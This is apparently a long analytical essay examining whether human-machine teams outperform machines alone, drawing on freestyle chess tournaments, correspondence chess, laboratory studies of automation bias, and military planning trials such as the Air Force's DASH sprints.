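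They did much of their work before the games began. In the first game of the final, Dobrov had neutralised their favourite line against his opening, the Sicilian Defence. For the third game they switched to a different line, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server. Stephen usually castled on move 7, but he chose a more common move because he hoped Dobrov would then follow the main line without stopping to think. On move 16 they advanced a pawn, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game from a few months earlier. They had played so quickly that, with 15 seconds added for each move, they now had two minutes more than they started with.

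After its preparation ran out, the team sometimes overruled the engines. On move 23, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the team moved its queen instead to push Dobrov's queen to a worse square. A few moves later, Fritz still gave Dobrov a slight edge. The team then opened up the side of the board where his pawns would become weak and won the only decisive game of the final.

They also described failures in their quarter-final against Jörg Blauert, an international master, one rank below grandmaster. In one game they ran short of time in a complicated position, chose badly and nearly lost. In the next they had Blauert in serious trouble, but argued about how to continue and lost their advantage. A second person doubled the number of lines they could examine, but the two had to agree on a move while the clock ran.

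### Kasparov's formula

Kasparov gave the result its lasting interpretation in his 2010 essay on chess and computers. In a passage reproduced in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he credits the amateurs with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concludes that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

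Nobody measured the processes that this formula compares. Most of the quarter-finalists were unwilling to say much about their methods, so Kasparov could not compare how ZackS worked with how the grandmasters worked. If a process counts as better because its users won, no result could disprove the formula.

Luck explains part of the result. If all eight quarter-finalists had been equally strong, each would have had a one-in-eight chance of winning the title. However, ZackS had already scored 12.5 points out of 15 in the two earlier stages, which would be remarkable for an average team. Cramton and Stephen were probably among the strongest entrants, though it is harder to explain why.

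One tournament cannot show which of the possible reasons explains the team's success. Stephen said he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, which gave him a large store of prepared openings and unusual knowledge of how engines behave. The team also had two people, several engines and an orderly process for choosing moves. To isolate the effect of that process, an organiser would have to teach it to grandmasters, or to a pair of amateurs without Stephen's experience, and see whether they improved.

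"Weak human" is also misleading, because the pair's ratings measured how well they played without help, while this tournament let players use engines. The pair may have had more practice at playing with engines than any of the grandmasters they met. In that case, the tournament showed that experts at a new task can beat people who are new to that task but expert at a related one.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) provides better evidence that playing chess and working with engines are different skills. It compared the same players across tournaments in ordinary chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, in which programs play alone but people select and tune them. The data came from 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*.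 Once engines entered the game, the players' ability at ordinary chess no longer gave them an advantage. Some people were persistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ability at ordinary chess.

Persistent differences between teams make it unlikely that freestyle results were mostly luck and support Kasparov's view that an amateur can outdo a grandmaster at this task. But people chose whether to enter these tournaments, which could distort the comparison. A weak player who enters probably has some special skill with engines, while a grandmaster may enter because of their skill at ordinary chess. Chess ability could therefore appear useless or harmful among entrants even if it would help any given person. The finding also compares teams only with each other, so it does not show whether the best teams beat an engine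 playing alone.

### The seven tournaments that followed

The organisers held seven more PAL/CSS tournaments by April 2008.

| Final | Winner | People behind the name |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen |
| April 2006 | Zor_Champ | A team in the United Arab Emirates using Hydra |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
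| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a mathematician and club player |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta |
| September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| April 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, a correspondence player |

Rajlich was the only repeat winner. He was an international master and had written one of the best engines of the time, so his success fits several theories equally well. His wife, also an international master, specialised in the French Defence, an opening with which the team won one game and drew four as Black in the 2007 final.

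ZackS never won again. In July 2007 the tournament reporter Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, published a rating list for freestyle players. ZackS stood 33rd of 118 with a rating of 2616 after 65 games, and Rajlich had 2740 (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The rating formula predicted that ZackS would score about a third of the points against Rajlich. This is the record of a good team that had one exceptional tournament, though rivals may also have copied its methods, and better engines may have left less for people to add.

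Cramton at least remained competitive. In 2008, playing under another name, he qualified for the eighth final, which Rajlich and Williams both missed. But ChessBase reported that chance played a large part in qualifying that year. Seven of the ten finalists had played White, and so moved first, in five of their nine games. Two other teams tied on points with the lower qualifiers but were eliminated on a tie-break.

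Other results were just as unstable. Nickel noted in *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* that the winners of the fourth event had placed only tenth in its preliminary stage. According to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the main tournament of the sixth event. It then finished sixth of ten in the final.

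Mission Control's first game in that final shows what a person could still add in 2007. The English team Flyingfatman steered the game into a sharp opening and castled on move 21, a relatively new idea. Mission Control was outside its stored openings but continued to move quickly. Three moves later, after a short analysis with its engine, the human team played a bishop move that prepared an attack on the king. The attack depended on a queen sacrifice six moves later, deeper than Mission Control was searching. By the time its search reached the sacrifice, its position was lost.

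Preparation against particular opponents seems to have mattered a lot. Looking back on the series, Nickel (2014) wrote in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs had been more clearly superior in round-robin tournaments than in open events with pairings announced at short notice. In round-robins, players could study their opponents in advance and choose openings to suit. Humans therefore made some of their contribution days before the game, much as a commander sets rules for a weapon before activating it.

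The human partner's value depended on the time control. The second freestyle event used faster games, and four engines playing alone reached the final stage. For the third, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to give the human partner more time for analysis. That averages 1 minute 45 seconds a move over a 40-move game, which is not far above the 30 to 60 seconds at which, as Scharre reported in 2016, the human had nothing to add.

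The labels in these tournaments don't always describe how a team played. Klosterfrau, which tied for second place in the sixth final, appears in the report as a centaur but let an engine play alone in seven of its nine games. Flyingfatman had done the same in the first six rounds of the main tournament. The human members of both teams still chose the engine and prepared its openings, so the results reflect human work, but they don't show that anyone improved the engine's moves during the game.

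### Freestyle teams against engines

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to compare the quality of the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which he revised in 2013, he used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events. A performance is roughly one entrant's games in one event, with at least 100 moves to analyse. He compared these with 849 performances by engines playing alone.

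Regan measured how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move and how much value the player's moves lost, on average, compared with that move. Half of the performances came from freestyle, so freestyle players should have filled about half of the top places if the two groups were equally good. They filled 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 when ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by average loss.

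A team could produce this pattern by finding the best move very often but making worse mistakes when it missed. Unequal thinking time is another explanation. The engines' lower average error came from matches in which they had two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a small increment per move.

Regan's method also had limits. Stockfish spent less than 20 seconds on most moves, far less than the players had. Regan argued that this was still enough to compare the overall quality of play. But if a team found a strong plan that Stockfish did not search deeply enough to recognize, the study would have counted it as an error, and centaur players said they contributed plans of this kind. The 850 performances also included engines that had entered the freestyle events without human partners. Regan's results therefore show that freestyle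 chess reached a very high standard, but they do not establish that the teams were better than their engines.

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed a more direct comparison between centaurs and engines. Thirty invited players competed over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or leave everything to an engine. Sixteen always played as centaurs, and only two relied entirely on engines. Nickel, who directed the tournament, reported that after 18 rounds the centaurs led the engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 in the 96 games between them.

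| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Moving first is an advantage for any player, and the engines scored 56% when they had White. The centaurs also had White more often. If they had played both colours equally often and scored at the same rate with each as they actually did, they would have taken about 54% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there.

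Even that small lead is uncertain. Only 37 of the 96 games had a winner, and 37 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs also did worse against the best machine, a private engine from Abu Dhabi running on powerful hardware. They played it in 30 of the 96 games, winning 4, losing 4 and drawing 22. Against all the other engines together, they won 20 games and lost 9. Complementarity requires a team to beat its better member, so outplaying weaker engines on weaker computers does not meet the standard.

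In one of Nickel's examples, the centaur player Erdogan Günes missed a win because he trusted his engines. He had a winning attack that began with a queen check, but several engines evaluated the position as a draw, so he exchanged queens and reached an equal endgame. His opponent, who was running another engine, Komodo, on the same position, saw how strong the check was. When Nickel tested the position later, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, while Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. Consulting another engine would have helped Günes, as long as it did not misjudge the position in the same way.

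Nickel listed other disadvantages of having a person on the team. Centaurs lose time operating their computers and make simple mistakes, such as misreading the output. An engine playing alone calculates without interruption, even during the opponent's turn. Several helpers can divide the analysis, but coordinating them takes time and requires a team that works well together, an early hint that cohesion matters as much as software. Three years later, in a tournament on the same server, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

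### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to consider a move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. If people needed only time to improve on an engine's play, these players should be able to do it.

For decades, the best correspondence chess players stood out clearly. Hans Berliner, the fifth world champion, finished with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship, finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins resulted from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards reports that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win. He attributes the change to affordable computers, huge databases of past games and, above all, a new generation of engines based on neural networks.

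Not long before, Edwards could still win by research. In one game he reached a position analysed in a specialist book, rejected the book's move and found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. The engines of the time rated the book's move higher because it kept an extra pawn, although the defender could block the position and draw. Edwards saw this because he knew how such endgames finish, many moves beyond the point where the engines stopped searching.

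His game against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final shows how little room remained. Edwards devised a four-step plan to force one of Osipov's pawns down the board, after which he could overwhelm the defence simply by regrouping his own pieces. The plan required very long manoeuvres, which engines still handled poorly. After dozens of moves he had pushed the pawn part of the way, and he believed he could force it further. But this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow either player to claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

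Nearly all games end in draws, which means that a better human partner rarely changes the result. This does not prove that the humans contribute nothing, because both sides have a human and an engine. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so an engine that almost never makes a losing mistake leaves its partner almost nothing to correct. The override formula predicts this for any very accurate machine.

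### A simulated centaur

In tournaments, the people, engines and methods all change at once. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, kept the players fixed and varied only how a team chose between their moves. They paired Maia, a chess program that had learned from human games and imitated a strong amateur, with Leela, a program that had learned only by playing against itself. If both programs chose the same move, the team played it; otherwise, a third program, the "manager", decided which to follow. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

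In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. The scores below are the share of available points, with a draw counting as half.

| How the team chose its moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A chess expert (a strong engine) judged both moves | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A program trained to know when each player was better | 0.54 |
| A program that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

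Every manager in the last three rows produced complementarity, since the team outscored Maia. The expert's own strength made surprisingly little difference. Its deepest-searching version would have scored 0.94 playing the game itself, but it raised the team's score only to 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it evaluated each move as if an expert, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the rest of the game. The trained manager saw only the position, not the two proposed moves, and chose between the players based on what it had learned from earlier games.

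This is the closest thing to a controlled test of Kasparov's formula. A better way of choosing between the same two players raised the score substantially, and knowing the players mattered more than being the best at chess. The trained manager still needed some chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that its network gave more weight to pieces under attack, although it had not been given the rules for how pieces move. They infer that a person who knew nothing about chess would probably fail as a centaur.

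They then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both the expert and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone when Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, but neither did when the gap was wider. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game still made large gains, so the weaker player could still help, but only in a few very important positions that the other managers could not identify. That manager also had an unfair advantage because it knew exactly how the opponent would reply.

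No people took part in the study, and a real centaur can do more than choose between two moves. Cramton and Stephen, for example, asked their engines new questions and explored the answers. But the simulation suggests why centaurs faded as engines improved. The human may still sometimes be right when the machine is wrong, but these cases become harder to recognise as they become rarer.

### How far the analogy carries

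*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022), by five writers, most of them American officers, applies the 2005 result to military AI. They call Kasparov's formula a law and argue that it can guide the design of command and control. By a "weak human" they mean someone who understands the machine's rules and limits but is not an expert in its specialty. They want entrance tests to look for people who can interpret data and follow machine logic, and they recommend more AI education throughout a military career.

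The chess evidence supports part of the argument made by Phillips-Levine and colleagues. Krakowski and colleagues found that skill with engines differs from skill at chess, so an army should not assume that its best tacticians will work best with software. The simulation also supports teaching operators where their system is strong and where it fails. However, Phillips-Levine and colleagues also predict that future wars will be won by the force that best uses algorithms to augment human decisions, rather than the one with the most computing power. Chess gives little reason to be confident in that prediction, since a strong engine on powerful hardware was matching the centaurs by 2014 and an engine was winning outright by 2017.

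They accept that the human role depends on how much time is available. In air combat or missile defence, they argue, operators may have to trust a proven system without intervening. Intelligence work allows more time and the data are more ambiguous, so analysts need to know how the software reached its conclusion. In their example, a system warns of economic blackmail because several state oil companies in a hostile country plan to shut refineries for maintenance while tankers are leaving port late. An analyst would have to ask how unusual the delays were and whether something else could explain them.

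This division matches the experience of freestyle chess, where faster games favoured engines. The organisers of the PAL/CSS tournaments could slow the clock when humans began to struggle, but an enemy will not give an officer more time. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike has slightly more than the average time for a move in the 2005 tournament, but may never have seen a similar situation.

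The oil example also shows where the analogy weakens. Both chess players see the whole board, and every piece is what it appears to be. Software that monitors refineries has only the information its sources report, and the hostile government may have invented some of it. Comparing two chess engines can expose an error because both have complete and correct information about the position. Two military systems that receive the same false report may produce the same wrong answer.

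Preparation was unusually valuable in chess because the rules were fixed. Every standard game starts from the same position, and players can reuse a discovery from one game unchanged in another, as happened with Stephen's sixteenth move. Military staffs also rehearse and study past operations, but the next crisis will involve different terrain, forces and politics. If Nickel was right, centaurs gained most of their advantage in the opening, which is the part of the game that least resembles war.

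Chess players can also find out whether they succeeded, because an engine can check each move afterwards and each game has a final score. Stephen could therefore learn from thousands of games when to believe an engine and when to overrule it. An analyst who dismisses the blackmail warning may never find out whether the threat was real, because the hostile government might have changed its mind or never had a plan. The analyst might face only a handful of comparable warnings in a career. Phillips-Levine and colleagues say this kind of work most requires familiarity with the machine, but it is also the work in which people can learn least from practice.

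## Laboratory experiments on people deciding with machine advice

Freestyle chess players chose their own engines, partners and methods, so their results reflect a mix of skill, preparation and luck. In a laboratory, a researcher can give many people the same problems and the same software, then measure how well the people and the software perform separately and together. Researchers have run hundreds of such experiments. Most tested civilians on tasks that had little to do with war, but a few asked cadets or soldiers to identify aircraft or approve strikes.

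### The average team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the three quantities compared in the centaur claim: the performance of the human alone (H), the machine alone (M) and the team (T).

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction, this is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

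g ≈ (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation.

If scores on a target-recognition test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of +0.5 means that the team scores 5 points higher on average than the baseline.

The teams did better than people working alone, with a g of +0.64, or 6.4 points on this imaginary test, but worse than whichever member was better alone, with a g of −0.23, or 2.3 points. The software usually helped the person, but giving the whole task to the stronger member would have worked better on average. Results varied widely between kinds of experiment.

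| Experiments | Team against its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, since a person can supply the idea for a picture or document and leave the routine detail to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the human and the machine each made the whole decision, and the human then chose the final answer. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the two partners separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a gain of +0.22 but are far too few to settle the matter. In a headquarters,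 drafting a course of action is closer to creating, while approving a strike is a decision.

The last two rows of the table show a reversal, which Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate with experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate software. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 90%. By the override formula, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the software's errors, and more if they overrode any of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a team is most likely to beat its better member when that member is the human, which will happen less often as software improves.

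### Newer models

Most of the software in those experiments was not generative AI, and the losses showed signs of shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis finds no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

Experiments with generative AI have not continued that trend. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and combine the newer studies. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and worse than their better member (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

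Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow a comparison between the team and its better member, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments can show that AI helps people, but not that people help AI. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those of late 2026. Still, better models do not seem to have removed the problem, and the theory gives little reason to expect that they would.

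*AutoAnalysis* suggests that dividing the labour may help, since teams that did so performed better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation across experiments that also differed in other ways, but it fits their earlier suspicion about creative tasks.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 39%. Teams with either model scored higher than either the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, which they could not have done simply by copying its answers.

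Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. They received a recommendation from the AI with an explanation but could not ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Nearly all of the gains from the advice came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right.

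Conversation may explain the difference, since a person who can question a model can test its reasoning, much as Cramton and Stephen did with their engines. But the two experiments also used different tasks, models and participants. An officer looking at a ranked list of aircraft is in roughly the same position as the people who received one-way advice. GPT-4o was already an old model when this analysis appeared. It got 29% of the questions wrong, so its partners had many errors to correct, and they would have far fewer with a current model.

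The conversation data are also relevant to a puzzle from chess, where skill with engines did not go with skill at the game. Riedl and Weidmann estimated separately how good each person was alone and with AI. The two abilities were distinct but positively correlated (up to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Chess tournaments may have hidden a similar link because players chose whether to enter. The people who worked best with AI wrote messages that showed they were thinking about what information the AI had, a skill that did not help them when they worked alone.

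An experiment on creative work also had mixed results. Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The human-AI teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, while the all-human teams produced better images. The human-AI teams' advertisements were also more alike. A staff that drafted courses of action this way might produce more of them without producing more distinct options.

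### How researchers measure automation bias

Averages like these do not show whether a team fails because people trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to trust it too much. It leads to errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An example of omission is when nobody notices a second launcher that the software did not mark. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

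Appropriate reliance lies between the two, but not always in the middle. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can. A pilot who intervened to show independent judgement would make a crash more likely.

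*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking a few features of its shape. After five practice rounds, participants had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

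After a participant answered, a supposed teammate usually offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Their willingness to switch on an AI's advice depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least AI background had a predicted 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

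The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better judges of it. But it has two weaknesses. Very few people were near the top of the scale, with three-quarters scoring below about 0.31 and the highest score at 0.86. The curve also includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows that people with the most AI background changed their minds less often, but not whether they were better at telling good advice from bad.

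### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had also attended university. The analysis of errors used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

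Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for civilians. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex, AI background and performance in practice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their aversion to algorithms. These figures are doubtful, however, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine conditions in the experiment involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have received it about 524 times over five rounds, and the analysis contains 516 trials.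 A cadet who was right from the start and then saw correct advice had no reason to change their answer but would count as having rejected the advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

This comparison cannot show that military education caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets also got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is little better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores should correct for some of this gap in skill, but probably not all of it.

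In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of the view through the sights of a remotely operated gun. A stranger carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera, approached friendly troops, and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those that recognition software adds, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

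Dobos and colleagues warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, so the labels added little, whereas an officer in a headquarters often has no independent view of the target. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which used a detailed replica of a decision-support system in military use. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve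 a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This seriously challenges the common prediction that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated that prediction without testing it, though he also stresses the limits of a single study. Approval rates show whom people trusted but not whether that trust was justified. Officers who approve fewer machine-generated strikes may be sparing civilians or rejecting good intelligence. The participants also knew that nobody would die and may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

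Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about what would lead them to trust AI in strategic decisions. The answers are useful to designers of these systems, but what officers say about trust may differ from what they do when given a recommendation and two minutes to decide.

### Showing confidence

In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence, which is meant to help people judge when to trust it, made no significant difference to team performance. The display can help only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Otherwise, it directs people's attention to the wrong cases.

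The aircraft experiments tested a cruder signal, a statement about how thoroughly developers had tested the system. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points among the 9,000 adults, but the West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of sound judgement. It would be in service, where a tested system should make fewer errors, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not improve anyone's score.

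Deciding what to do about a confidence figure of 70% takes longer than reading it, but how much longer is hard to say because researchers have often measured only accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues ask them to report completion time as well. A remedy that improves accuracy in the laboratory could still make a team too slow for dynamic targeting, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this.

### Explaining the advice

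Explaining the machine's advice has had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations. The 2026 update found that teams given AI explanations improved more on the performance of people working alone, but it did not report a similar gain over the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between participants' trust in the machine and in human officers.

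These results are consistent with explanations making people more willing to accept advice. That is different from making them better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, which they need to do to outperform it. People in the one-way advice experiment that Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed had explanations, yet they still performed worse than people working alone when the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. That research also supports designs that make users check the answer independently.

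Checking a machine's advice takes time. An officer with forty approvals to give in an hour has 90 seconds for each. Spending 20 seconds reading an explanation would use more than a fifth of that time before the officer had looked at any other evidence. An explanation could save time if it pointed to the one item that needed checking, such as a three-day-old satellite photograph.

### Answering before the machine

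Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This forces them to look at the evidence and guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also records how often people would have been right alone, so a headquarters could work out whether its officers were improving the software's answers or making them worse.

Every participant in the aircraft experiments followed this procedure, so the experiments cannot show whether it helps. The procedure may have contributed to the low rates of switching, since people can also become anchored to their own answers.

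Evidence from medicine suggests that teams can do better when the machine goes first. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT diagnosed patients. When ChatGPT went first and the doctors gave a second opinion, the diagnoses were better than those of either alone. In the reverse order, they were worse than ChatGPT's own. Reversing the order may also have changed who made the final decision, so the study does not isolate the effect of anchoring. It does suggest that a headquarters should not assume it is safer for people to commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's advice.

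Committing first also takes the most time of any remedy, because the person has to do the task unaided before getting help. That took at most 10 seconds per aircraft. A staff that drew up its own course of action before looking at the machine's would lose most of the time the machine was supposed to save. The staff might reserve the procedure for decisions where a mistake would be especially harmful.

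### Feedback on errors

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. In the aircraft experiments, participants received feedback during practice on their own answers, which taught them nothing about the AI. Those who later received AI advice were about one percentage point less likely to switch answers for each additional question they had answered correctly in practice. This is reasonable for people who have discovered that they are good at the task.

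Feedback about results can also mislead people. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a game in which people worked with several AI agents and saw the consequences of a decision only later. Participants adjusted their behaviour unequally after gains and losses. An officer might similarly abandon a good system after one disastrous strike, or keep trusting a poor one because its mistakes happened to do no harm.

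Feedback adds no work at the moment of decision because it comes afterwards, but it requires training time and somebody who knows the right answer. The organisers of an exercise know which vehicles were launchers, but the wreckage from a real strike may not show this.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. A watch officer may look at similar recommendations for 12 hours, and Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies after the first half-hour. Short experiments cannot detect boredom or the slow loss of skill.

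The machine advice in these experiments is also wrong too often to be realistic. In the aircraft experiments it was wrong half of the time, because the researchers needed enough wrong advice to study, but no army would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The low rates at which cadets followed wrong advice may therefore understate how often officers would follow it from a system that had been right for months.

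Every problem in these experiments had an answer that the researchers could mark, or at least a score. This made them more like a game of chess than like much of a commander's work.

Participants usually worked alone with a machine they had not used before. The conversation experiment found that some people are much better partners for AI than others, but it did not show how they improve over months of working with it or how a staff of twenty shares what its members have learned. Familiarity could teach officers where a system fails, or it could lead them to stop checking for failures.

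Researchers also assigned the wrong advice at random. A team that catches three in five random errors might catch far fewer errors that an opponent had designed to look plausible.

Finally, the participants had no superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could instruct its personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. The error would then be the organisation's, not a biased operator's. They propose studying this in experiments with whole teams. A chain of command can also hide where advice came from. The Israeli personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than the machine, but in a real headquarters an officer's report may summarise the machine's output.

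## Military planning trials and wargames in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing planning software with the kind of crews who would use it in war. Its published results favour machines far more than the laboratory results do. That summer, researchers at the US Army War College watched officers use a language model in wargames and became worried about its effect on the officers' thinking.

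### Three trials in Las Vegas

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A training squadron hosts them at an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, so companies and allied officers can take part without access to secret networks. The operators are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks. Programmers have about two weeks to build their tools, and they often sit beside the operators and change the software in response to their comments. Each trial in 2025 covered one step of an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The Air Force wanted an AI staff officer that drafts reports and plans, rather than an AI commander that orders the use of force, according to Breaking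 Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*.

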